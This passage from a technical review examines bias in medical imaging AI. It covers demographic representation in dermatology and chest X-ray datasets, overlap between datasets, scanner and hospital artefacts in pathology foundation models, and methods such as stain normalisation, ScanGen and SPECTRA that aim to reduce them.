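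For skin disease, though, some evidence indicates that journal images are closer to hospital practice than this account suggests. Kim and colleagues obtained 10,524 photographs from dermatology consultations at Yale's hospitals. They turned every photograph into an embedding with DINOv2, a general image network they had not used in their own training. They then measured the distance from each Yale photograph to the most similar image in each of four other collections, using 10,000 images per collection.

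| Collection | Where the images come from | Median distance to the nearest image | Share of Yale photographs with their closest match here |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPMC | Journal articles | 0.239 | 51.5% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Community-contributed photographs with labels for disease and skin type | 0.262 | 21.2% |
| SCIN | Smartphone photographs from volunteers | 0.270 | 20.7% |
| DermNet | Teaching collection | 0.299 | 6.5% |

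MedPMC-CLIP also worked better than BMC-CLIP on the Yale photographs, which came from patients whose data was not used to train it. Each model searched for images matching a description of a skin finding, such as a raised red patch. The share of searches with a correct photograph among the first five results was 11.7 percentage points higher for MedPMC-CLIP.

There are two reasons for caution about the distances. First, they are measured only from the Yale photographs to the published ones, so a journal image that resembles nothing at Yale does not worsen MedPMC's score, and a collection full of rare cases can score well if it also contains enough ordinary ones. Second, the Yale patients were seen in hospital, where doctors tend to call in a dermatologist when a case is severe or puzzling, and journals tend to publish such cases. Photographs from a family doctor's practice might be further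 from MedPMC and closer to SCIN, whose volunteers photographed their own skin.

Similar-looking images could also come from very different patients, and none of this work describes those patients. Kim and colleagues break their results down by specialty, Yang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues by field, and Zhu and colleagues by benchmark. None of them breaks results down by age, sex, ethnicity or skin tone, so a model could improve on every average here and still get worse for one group of patients. Kim and colleagues counted MedPMC's images by type, and the information they attach to each image covers the source article, licence, caption and kind of figure, but not the patient. The woman's age and sex are probably in the first paragraph of her case report, but anyone who wants to know whom the dataset represents would have to extract such details from the articles.

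## Counting which patients are in the data

An audit of patients compares each group's share of a dataset with its share of the people the model will serve. Auditors first have to find or estimate details that weren't stored with the images, and decide which population to compare with. They also need to check that datasets with different names contain different patients. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) took these steps for public images of skin disease in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*. Their atlas, SkinMap, combines 1,135,082 images from 29 datasets.

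### Which details come with the images

*Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 medical imaging datasets of at least 10,000 images each. Twelve include no demographic information, and only four, all American, include race. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert include age, sex and race, and PadChest includes age and sex, because their scans come from patient records. For figures taken from journals, the only source of patient details is the article. PMC-15M includes no patient details, and PMC-OA includes only age.

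Competitions in which research teams test their models on the same images have similar gaps. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 249 competitions from 2018 to 2023, with 458 tasks. The organisers reported the patients' sex for 30% of tasks, a full age distribution for 5%, and partial age information, such as an average, for another 26%. Developers go on training and testing models on this data for years after a competition ends, usually with no way to find out which groups of patients it includes.

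For images taken from articles, a program that extracts patients' details from the text could also take the country from the authors' addresses. Extracting these details is harder for a figure from a study of 200 patients, where the article may give only the group's average age. Race and skin tone are even harder to extract, because many authors mention them only when they matter to the diagnosis.

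### Estimating the rest from the image

Dermatologists often grade skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very fair skin that always burns in the sun) to type VI (the darkest). Gröger and colleagues estimated skin types for images in SkinMap, which raised the share of images with a skin type by 97.1 percentage points, so fewer than 3% had one originally.

To fill the gaps, they turned whatever each dataset recorded about the condition, body part, and patient's age and sex into short captions. They trained eight contrastive models on the images and captions and three other models on the images alone, then merged the output of all eleven into one embedding of 1,024 numbers per image. For each attribute, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers. They set the weights using images with a known skin type, age or sex, and applied the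 probe to the rest. This can work because embeddings, like CheXzero's, retain information about the patient.

They tested the probes on held-out images from the same collection and on two datasets they had kept out of the embedding models' training: PAD-UFES-20, which contains smartphone photographs from Brazil, and Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), which contains 656 photographs from Stanford. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, with a maximum of 1.

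| Attribute | Test images | Probe | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Same collection | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Sex | PAD-UFES-20 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Skin type, six levels | Same collection | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Skin type, six levels | PAD-UFES-20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Skin type, broad groups | Same collection | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Skin type, broad groups | DDI | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The probe sorted skin into broad groups fairly well, even on new data. It was barely better than guessing at placing the Brazilian photographs on the six-level scale, though most mistakes were between neighbouring types. Five dermatologists labelled 150 cases and agreed with the model more than with one another, which is reassuring about the model but also means the "correct" labels are uncertain.

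Gröger and colleagues also compare their estimated shares with the shares among images that already had labels, and the two match closely. Children, for example, make up 3.0% of the full atlas and 2.8% of the labelled part. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier fitted to labelled images tends to reproduce their mix and could do so even if the unlabelled images were quite different.

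Gröger and colleagues estimate that skin types V and VI make up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. The 5.8% is a rough figure, but the gap is too large for the probe's errors alone to explain. If the probe had missed half of the type V and VI images and never mislabelled any others, the true share would be 11.6%. To account for the whole gap, it would have to have missed about 87% of them, which is hard to reconcile with its score on DDI.

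### Choosing the population to compare with

A group's representation ratio is its share of the data divided by its share of the reference population, so a ratio of 1 means the shares are equal. For skin types V and VI, the ratio is 5.8 / 43.8, or 0.13. For children, it is 3.0 / 31.2, or 0.10.

Both ratios depend on the reference used for comparison. Gröger and colleagues wanted to rule out that the images merely reflect a shortage of dermatologists in some countries, so they used outpatient visit statistics and a study of skin type in an ethnically diverse population, as well as global population figures. They acknowledge that many of the source archives focus on skin cancer, which is rare in children, and that consent rules are stricter for children. A company building a mole checker for adults could reasonably ignore the ratio of 0.10 for children, but it is a serious concern for a company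 building an app to recognise eczema.

Reinke and colleagues compared each region's share of competition tasks with its share of the world's population in 2020. About 70% of tasks used data from the United States, 16% from China and 13% from Germany. North America was over-represented by a factor of 15.9 and Europe by 7.9, while the ratio was 0.5 for Asia, 0.2 for South America and 0.1 for Africa. The ratio for Africa is rounded up from about 0.06, since the continent has about 17% of the world's people and provided data for 1.0% of tasks. Oceania provided data for only 2.4% of tasks but was over-represented roughly fourfold, because it has about half a percent of the world's people.

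These ratios count tasks, not patients. A task with data from three continents counts once for each continent, and a task with 17 training cases counts as much as one with 22,000. Using the world's population as the reference is also debatable, because people in poor countries get fewer scans. Africa's ratio would probably be higher if the reference were people who have scans. But that reference would reflect unequal access to scanners, so a model meant for a newly equipped hospital in Malawi would appear to have adequate data.

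Dataset builders can find more varied data by looking for it. In *CLIMB*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) prioritised under-represented regions when they combined 44 public clinical datasets, and the combined data came from 18 countries, including Vietnam, Iraq, India and Brazil.

Queiroz and colleagues also report that the Global South makes up less than 0.7% of text datasets, a much smaller figure that readers can easily mistake for one about medical images. They cite Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024). *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* audited nearly 4,000 general datasets, none of them of medical images. Its list of key findings gives 0.7 as a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, and puts the share of content from organisations in Africa and South America at under 0.2%. Neither percentage belongs in an audit of medical images,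 because the paper covered none and counted where the organisations that created the datasets were based, not where the people in the data live.

### Race in the two main chest X-ray datasets

MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert make the counting easier because they include most of the patient attributes. The shares below come from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

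| Share of images | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Black | 15.6% | 5.4% |
| Asian | 3.1% | 10.5% |
| Other | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Female | 47.8% | 40.7% |
| Black women | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Aged 80 or over | 15.1% | 16.0% |

About 14% of the US population is Black, so the ratio of dataset share to population share for Black patients is about 1.1 in the Boston data and 0.4 in the Stanford data. About 6% of the population is Asian, and the ratios for Asian patients are roughly 0.5 for Boston and 1.7 for Stanford. Each dataset may represent its own hospital's patients well and still be a poor basis for a national model. Pooling the two would bring both groups closer to their national shares, but more than a fifth of the images would remain in the "other" category, where an auditor cannot tell groups apart.

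The table also counts images rather than people. A patient who spends three weeks in intensive care may have twenty X-rays, while someone with a cough has one. Auditors should count patients as well, particularly if some groups tend to reach hospital later and sicker.

### Groups within groups

Gaps can be much larger for specific subgroups than overall shares suggest. Black women make up 2.6% of CheXpert's images, or about 5,800. If they have a collapsed lung as often as other patients in the dataset (8.7%), about 500 of those images show one. If 13.9% of those 500 are from women aged 18 to 40, matching that age group's share of the whole dataset, about 70 remain. A developer who holds back a tenth for testing would have about seven images, too few to estimate reliably how often the model misses the condition in young Black women.

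In SkinMap, Gröger and colleagues describe the group of children with skin types V and VI as effectively empty, although one of their 29 sources, PASSION, consists of 4,145 images from a children's dermatology project in Sub-Saharan Africa. Both statements can be true because those images make up only about 0.4% of the atlas. If age and skin type were unrelated in the reference population, the group would make up about 14% of it. If PASSION were the only source of images for this group, the group's share of the atlas would then be at most about 0.03 times its share of the population. Those images would have little effect on a model trained on the whole atlas, but they could be the most valuable in the collection for a team that needs a test set for eczema on dark skin. An audit should therefore report counts as well as percentages.

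Disease can also be counted in combination with the other attributes. Gröger and colleagues found that the range of diagnoses available for fair skin grew over the years, while for skin types V and VI it stayed close to zero. Some diagnoses appeared in only one release. For example, all 1,308 images coded as an unspecified viral rash date from 2020. Images of nail disease are scarce for all patients.

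### Datasets that are not really separate

The last step is to check whether the datasets overlap. Gröger and colleagues compared every pair using the Fréchet distance between their embeddings:

FD(a, b) = ‖μₐ − μᵦ‖² + Tr( Σₐ + Σᵦ − 2(ΣₐΣᵦ)^½ )

Here μ is the average embedding of a dataset, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the embeddings spread around that average. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The distance is zero if two datasets have the same μ and Σ.

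Several pairs of datasets were almost identical. SkinCAP was a subset of Fitzpatrick17k, and CAN2000 matched the larger CAN5600. The images for a 2017 skin cancer competition closely resembled those in the archive of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital. Derm1M, which has 412,038 images gathered from teaching materials on the web, closely resembled SkinMap's collection of figures from PubMed Central.

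These overlaps weaken many published external tests. A model trained on Fitzpatrick17k and tested on SkinCAP is being tested on its own training data, so a high score is not evidence of how it performs on new patients. The same risk applies to a model trained on journal figures and tested on Derm1M. Two of the six chest X-ray datasets that Yang and colleagues used come from Bethesda, Maryland, so training on one and testing on the other is also a doubtful external test.

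A small distance between two datasets suggests that they may share patients but doesn't prove it, because unrelated clinics with similar patients and cameras could also produce similar datasets. Datasets can also share patients without being close, since a few hundred shared patients might hardly change the average of a large dataset. Gröger and colleagues removed duplicates by matching identification numbers, which would miss a photograph that a website had copied under a new file name. The safest check is to search for near-identical images across the training and test sets, and to match patient numbers wherever they exist.

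Overlap in content also limits how much each new dataset adds. For each year, Gröger and colleagues measured the distance from the new images to their nearest neighbours among the older ones, and divided it by the distance they would expect if the new images had been drawn from the old pool. A ratio of 1 means a release adds nothing new. Between 2017 and 2025 the field added more than a million images, but the ratio stayed near 1 except in 2024, when a competition released 401,059 images cropped from whole-body photographs. Those images came almost entirely from fair-skinned adults in Europe and North America.

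### Text in one language

Of the 24 datasets that Queiroz and colleagues compared, only PadChest has text in a language other than English. The text encoder of a contrastive model trained on the others therefore learns to match images with English phrases only. A hospital in Alicante or Hanoi could still use the image encoder with a classifier trained on its own labels. But to search old scans by their reports, or have the model draft new ones, it would have to translate the text or train the model further.

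Language also skews the data in a less obvious way, because the reports come from countries where radiologists write in English. The data therefore reflect those countries' diseases, referral habits and stock phrases for a normal chest. Translating the reports would not correct the skew in diseases or referral habits. Mehmood and colleagues note that many influential evaluations include little data from children, patients who do not speak English, or low- and middle-income countries.

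### Whether absence lowers accuracy

A low ratio does not prove that a model will do worse for a group. The clearest test is to change the mix of patients and keep everything else the same. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained three kinds of neural network on different proportions of men and women from two public chest X-ray datasets. When one sex was too scarce in the training images, accuracy for that sex fell consistently. Since the hospitals and labels stayed the same, the imbalance is the likely cause.

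Evidence from ordinary datasets is harder to interpret. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) describes a model that predicted acute kidney injury from the health records of 703,782 adults and did worse for women, who made up 6.38% of them. That is still about 45,000 women, so a large number did not guarantee equal results. But the women may also have differed from the men in ways that made the prediction harder.

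Skin images provided an early test of both explanations. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues tested existing skin disease models on DDI, a dataset they had created with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The models did much worse than in their original tests, particularly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Dermatologists also did worse on those images, which suggests that some were harder to diagnose and that the doctors who label training images may make more mistakes on dark skin. However, further training on DDI closed the gap between light and dark skin, so missing data was probably a large part of the problem.

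The latest test, on brain scans, did not find a consistent gap. *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, July 2026) tested four foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. The first task was to tell dementia patients from healthy people, using MRI scans of 50 people in Nigeria and 97 in the United States. The second was to outline brain tumours in 146 scans from Sub-Saharan Africa and 150 from the Netherlands. The second task used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

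| Task | Model | African scans | US or Dutch scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia (AUC) | Ordinary network, no pretraining | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| | BrainIAC, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| | 3DINO, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| | MedSAM2 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| | Medical-SAM2 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Tumour outline (Dice) | Ordinary network, no pretraining | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| | BrainIAC | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| | 3DINO | 0.73 | 0.78 |
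| | MedSAM2 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| | Medical-SAM2 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Mouheb and colleagues conclude that the models have no inherent bias against African patients, and that the number of training scans matters more than where they come from. The second claim is well supported. Adding 625 Dutch scans to the training data raised BrainIAC's score on the Dutch tumours from 0.62 to 0.80, and the ordinary network's from 0.62 to 0.82.

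The first half goes further than the data allows. Each dementia test on the Nigerian data used about 25 people, which gives an AUC of 0.85 a margin of error of roughly ±0.16, so the tests could easily miss a gap of 0.05 or even 0.10. The Nigerian patients with dementia and the healthy volunteers also differ greatly in age, so a model could score well by recognising older brains. The African and Dutch tumour tests are not equivalent, because about a third of the African cases are not gliomas, whereas the Dutch dataset is a glioma collection.

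Most of the models also had some training on scans from the same source as the test, so the results do not show how a model trained only in Boston would perform in a Lagos hospital. The nearest test is MedSAM2's tumour outlining, which used no local training and scored better on the African scans. But MedSAM2 was given a box around the tumour, taken from the correct outline. Mouheb and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on standard datasets often did worse on African scans.

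The results for skin and brain may differ because skin colour changes how a rash looks in a photograph but does not show in an MRI scan of the brain. A model trained on few dark-skinned patients has few examples of how rashes look on dark skin. In brain scans, most differences between countries would come from the scanners, the stage of disease and the patients' ages. A low ratio is therefore a reason to test a model on that group, including for underdiagnosis, before assuming that it fails or works.

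### What dataset makers and companies have to document

The most detailed guidance is voluntary. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in December 2024. The project asks dataset makers to describe which groups are in the data, how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and what is missing and why. It asks developers who use a dataset to identify groups at risk of harm and report results for those groups. Reinke and colleagues are helping to revise the reporting guideline for imaging competitions, with new items on demographics and representativeness.

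Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Companies must also take account of the geographical setting where people will use the system. In effect, the reference population is the intended patients, not the world population. The Act also permits companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. That could help in Europe, where datasets such as PadChest do not include race.

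AI in a medical device usually counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these rules to such devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. Under either timetable, Article 10 did not yet bind makers of medical devices in December 2026.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on guidance, which is not legally binding even in its final form. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles of good machine learning practice, one of which is that datasets should represent the intended patients. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices, which recommends that companies describe the demographics of their training and test data and report performance by subgroup. A company that ignores FDA guidance can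 expect questions when it applies to sell its device, and these would be hard to answer if it trained its model on journal figures.

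## Finding the marks that scanners and hospitals leave on images

A dataset can include the right patients and still mislead a model, because every image carries traces of how and where it was made. Most research on these traces uses pathology slides, since a lab can scan the same slide on several machines and know that any difference comes from the scanner. X-rays are harder to compare this way because repeating one would expose the patient to more radiation, and the patient would never be in exactly the same position.

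### From tissue to image file

Suppose the woman's doctors send half of her biopsy to each of two hospital labs. Each lab preserves the tissue in formalin, cuts a very thin slice and stains it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. Even if both labs follow the same protocol, their slides can be different shades of pink. *Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis* (2024), a review, lists what can change the colour and texture at this stage: the time before and during preservation, the thickness of the slice, and the maker, batch and age of the stain.

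The scanner then adds its own differences. According to Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, the optics affect sharpness, the light source affects contrast, and each manufacturer's software compresses and processes the image differently. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* (2026) describes slides from three institutions, each with a different scanner. One scanner produced warm colours and staining so dense that the strongest areas lost detail, another produced cold colours and weaker staining, and the third produced neutral colours but a noisier background.

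Pathologists generally learn to look past these differences, but encoders are not trained to. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training methods for pathology models capture any difference between images, including technical ones.

### When the hospital gives away the diagnosis

These marks become a shortcut when one hospital contributes most of the cases of a disease. The best-known early demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two. In the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data,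 a rule that predicted pneumonia for every Mount Sinai X-ray and none of the NIH ones would have had an AUC of 0.86.

Zech and colleagues' network could tell images from two hospitals apart almost perfectly. When trained to detect pneumonia on data from both, it had an AUC of 0.93 on new patients from those hospitals but only 0.82 in Indiana. To check the cause, they resampled the data into versions that differed only in the hospitals' pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose at the original hospitals but not in Indiana.

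The same problem affects The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection on which developers have trained and tested many pathology models. Its tumour samples came from more than 140 institutions, and each slide has a site code. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A hospital that sent both kidney and lung tumours therefore has two codes, and the code alone identifies the type of cancer. If a hospital sent only kidney tumours, a model could learn to associate that hospital's stain colour with kidney cancer. Because TCGA digitised its slides centrally, much of the difference between sites probably comes from how each lab cut and stained the tissue.

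In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) found that even within a single cancer, survival, mutations and tumour stage varied between TCGA sites, so a model could predict them partly by recognising the site. Ethnicity also varied between sites, which could lead models to rely on demographic shortcuts. Howard and colleagues recommend never putting slides from one site in both the training and the test data.

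### Predicting the hospital from the embedding

The simplest test for these marks is to train a small classifier to predict the hospital from a model's embeddings. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian et al., 2023) did this with 8,579 TCGA slides. The classifier identified the site with 70% accuracy using embeddings from a network trained without medical images, and with over 86% accuracy using embeddings from a network trained to classify TCGA's cancers. These accuracies reflect biology as well as staining, because sites contributed different cancers and recognising the cancer narrows down the site.

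Mengliang Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, reduced the differences between hospitals' patients by using only breast cancer slides from white women aged 60 to 79, with 20 slides from each of four TCGA hospitals. Zhang cut the slides into small patches, kept 4,029 and trained a classifier to identify the hospital each patch came from. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

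| Model | Training material | Accuracy at naming the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | Pathology images | 92% |
| H-Optimus-0 | Pathology images | 81% |
| UNI | Pathology images | 78% |
| MUSK | Pathology images and text | 69% |
| CONCH | Pathology images and text | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | Everyday photographs | 60% |
| TITAN | Pathology images and text | 57% |

With only 80 slides, gaps of a few points mean little. Low accuracy at predicting the hospital is not always good. ResNet-50 scored low, but it was also the worst at telling two types of breast cancer apart, so its embeddings probably contain less information of every kind. High accuracy shows only that the embedding contains information about the hospital. Whether a diagnostic model built on the embedding uses that information depends on whether hospital and disease are correlated in its training data.

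### Rescanning the same slide

A stricter test is to scan the same tissue on different machines. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides on each of five machines, then turned the scans into embeddings with 14 models. Each slide came from a different patient, and all came from one Stockholm hospital.

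For each slide scanned on one machine, one study looked up the most similar scan from another machine and checked whether it showed the same physical slide. Between a Grundium scanner and a Philips one, the match was correct 81.8% of the time with the CONCHv1.5 encoder and 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Between two machines of the same Hamamatsu model, nearly every slide was matched correctly with every encoder, which confirms that the mismatches come from differences between scanners.

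Measuring how far each embedding moves between scanners is less reliable. The ResNet trained on everyday photographs looked the steadiest by that measure because it placed all the slides close together, whichever patient they came from. Its match rate was among the worst. A team that runs this test should check that the embeddings still distinguish different patients.

A lab with only one scanner can simulate part of the variation. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes how to shift the staining of existing images towards measured reference conditions and track how a model's performance changes.

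### The robustness index

Rescanning a slide shows the effect of the scanner but not of the lab. PathoROB, a benchmark from Kömen and colleagues, covers both by comparing tissue from different hospitals. It has around 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes such as "tumour" and "normal".

Its main measure, the robustness index, takes each patch and finds the k patches with the most similar embeddings, leaving out any from the same slide or patient. It counts two kinds of neighbour:

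- SO: same class, other hospital
- OS: other class, same hospital

The index adds up both counts over all patches and divides:

RI = ΣSO / (ΣSO + ΣOS)

The score counts only neighbours that share either the image's tissue type or its hospital, but not both. It is 1 if they all share the tissue type and 0 if they all share the hospital. A neighbour that shares both could be close for either reason, and one that shares neither is not evidence for either.

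Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 4 | 2 |
| Normal | 3 | 1 |

Here SO is 2 and OS is 3, so the index for this patch alone would be 2/5, or 0.4. Counts from different patches are added before dividing, so if a second patch has one SO neighbour and no OS neighbours, the index for the two together is 3/6, or 0.5, rather than the average of 0.4 and 1.

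The result depends on k. According to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), PathoROB finds the k at which each model's neighbours best predict the tissue class, then uses the median of those values for all models. This puts every model on the same scale, though not always at its own best k. An earlier version of the index, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025), could exceed 1, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

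*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 across the 20 models Kömen and colleagues tested. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Phikon-v2 scored 0.470, near the bottom. Of its informative neighbours, 47% had the right tissue from another hospital and 53% had the wrong tissue from the same hospital, so the hospital influenced which images were neighbours slightly more than the disease did.

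The 0.470 is an average over three datasets. On one of them, Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides that may contain breast cancer, Phikon-v2 scored only 0.023, meaning that about 98 of every 100 informative neighbours were the wrong tissue from the same hospital. Yet 94% of all its neighbours had the right tissue type. The index left out nearly all of these because they came from the patch's own hospital. A developer who tested Phikon-v2 only on hospitals it already had examples from would therefore think it performed very well.

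These marks are dangerous when hospital and diagnosis are linked. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of PathoROB's creators work, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

### The same AUC with different probabilities

Scanner differences can also do harm without affecting the AUC, the measure that most papers report. Thiringer and colleagues trained classifiers on TCGA breast cancers to predict tumour grade and three proteins that guide treatment, then applied them to all five scans of each Stockholm slide. The AUC was mostly similar across scanners, but for most pairs of scanners the predicted probabilities were systematically higher on one than on the other.

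Both can be true because AUC depends only on how the model ranks the patients. In this invented example, a hospital replaces scanner 1 with scanner 2, and the model flags any tumour that it estimates is more than 50% likely to be high grade.

| Patient | High grade? | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 62% |
| B | Yes | 58% | 41% |
| C | No | 45% | 30% |
| D | No | 20% | 12% |

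The AUC is 1 on both scanners, but patient B's score falls below the cut-off on scanner 2, so sensitivity drops from 100% to 50%.

Thiringer and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistent predictions were across the five scans of each slide. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on the protein HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on the oestrogen receptor. Agreement alone can mislead. The ResNet's HER2 predictions were fairly consistent despite a poor AUC, probably because only 8.8% of the tumours were positive and it classified most slides as negative on every scanner.

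A hospital that buys a new scanner should therefore rescan some old slides and count how many patients change category.

### Models trained on images with text

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on images alone, but the few results on image-text models are mostly encouraging. In Thiringer and colleagues' study, CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were among the steadiest models on every embedding measure and had the best agreement between scanners on four of five tasks, although other models had higher AUCs. BIFOLD reports that image-text models were also among the best on PathoROB.

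One comparison suggests that training with text itself helps. CONCHv1.5 was built from the weights of UNI, a model trained only on images, and then trained further to match images with text. UNI's embeddings moved more between scanners than almost any other model's, while those of CONCHv1.5 were among the steadiest. Thiringer and colleagues think the reason is variety, since CONCH learned from over a million image-caption pairs taken from PubMed, which come from many labs. The captions may also matter, because they rarely name the scanner and an encoder therefore gains little from representing it. If that is the explanation, the benefit may not extend to models trained on chest X-ray reports, which often mention the equipment.

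*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) studied rare tumours called sarcomas and their lookalikes, using 112 cases, each scanned on three makes of scanner. The classifiers were trained on slides from one make and tested on slides from an Aperio scanner. When the training slides came from a make other than Aperio, accuracy fell noticeably for two image-text models, CONCHv1.5 and PRISM. It held up for TITAN, which also uses text, and for UNI-v2, which doesn't. Models trained with text therefore still need testing on the scanner a hospital uses.

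### Removing the marks

Stain normalisation, the oldest remedy, adjusts the colours of every slide to match a reference slide. It needs few resources but solves only part of the problem. Howard and colleagues could still identify the site a slide came from after common forms of colour normalisation. Differences in sharpness and compression remain, and the adjustment can remove colour that matters for the diagnosis.

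Another approach corrects the embedding instead of the image. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted one model's embeddings of the same tissue from several scanners. The embeddings formed clouds of similar shape in different positions, as if each scanner had shifted them by a nearly constant amount. If so, subtracting each scanner's average embedding should bring the clouds together. This works only if each scanner's images come from a similar mix of patients.

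For example, suppose one number in the embedding is 10 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, with no scanner effect. If 90% of hospital A's patches are tumour and 10% of hospital B's are, the averages are 9 and 1. Subtracting each hospital's average changes tumour to 1 at hospital A and 9 at hospital B, and normal tissue at B to −1. A tumour patch from A is now closer to B's normal tissue than to B's tumours, so the correction has introduced a difference between hospitals that wasn't there before.

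More careful versions of both methods help but do not solve the problem. Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with batch correction, which makes embeddings from different hospitals more alike, but performance still dropped between hospitals.

Mengliang Zhang instead trained a small network on top of the frozen encoder to keep information about the disease while making it hard for a second classifier to identify the hospital. For Phikon-v2, accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 92% to 48%, while the AUC for breast cancer type barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.94. These results come from the same four hospitals, so they don't show whether the network would help at a fifth.

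#### Training on matched scans

If a lab has scanned the same slides on several machines, it can train a model to ignore differences between the scanners. ScanGen, from Carloni and colleagues, adds a small network after a frozen encoder. Its loss pulls together embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners and pushes apart embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner. At the same time, the network learns to predict from lung cancer slides whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene.

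Carloni and colleagues had 323 specimens scanned on six machines and kept 224 of them for testing. They measured how much the model's score for a specimen varied between scanners, relative to its average. ScanGen reduced this variation by 8% to 69%, depending on the encoder, and slightly raised the AUC for all five. Training on more types of scanner helped, up to about five, but pairing two similar Leica machines helped little. The method's weakness is that the new network serves only one task, so a lab that also wanted to predict tumour grade would have to train another.

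SPECTRA, released in November 2026, changes the encoder itself, so any later task can use the result. It was trained on a public set of 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, with the images aligned so that the same spot can be found in each. Each training step takes 900 spots in two combinations of stain and scanner. For a patch from the first combination, the model must pick out the same spot among all the patches from the second. Because these candidates share one stain and scanner, recognising the stain or scanner doesn't help. Training changes only a small set of added weights, less than 5% of the size of the encoder, and requires no diagnoses.

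SPECTRA's developers tested it on seven pathology models. These are four of them, before and after.

| Model | Robustness index | Same spot found on another scanner | Average AUC on 38 tumour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 85.8% → 99.5% | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 86.8% → 99.5% | 0.660 → 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 93.9% → 99.7% | 0.675 → 0.698 |
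| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 85.4% → 99.1% | 0.679 → 0.688 |

On Camelyon alone, Phikon-v2 went from 0.023 to 0.775. The index is biased in SPECTRA's favour, though, because SPECTRA's developers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, and so picked the version that scored well on it. The last column is fairer, since they didn't use those tasks to choose the version. The AUC rose for all seven models, but by no more than 0.04.

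Calibration got worse for four of the seven models, and for three of them by more than the variation between training runs. Much of the decline was on one small breast cancer dataset. A lab that switches to a SPECTRA version of its model should still recheck the model's predicted probabilities, because a steadier embedding does not guarantee that they are reliable.

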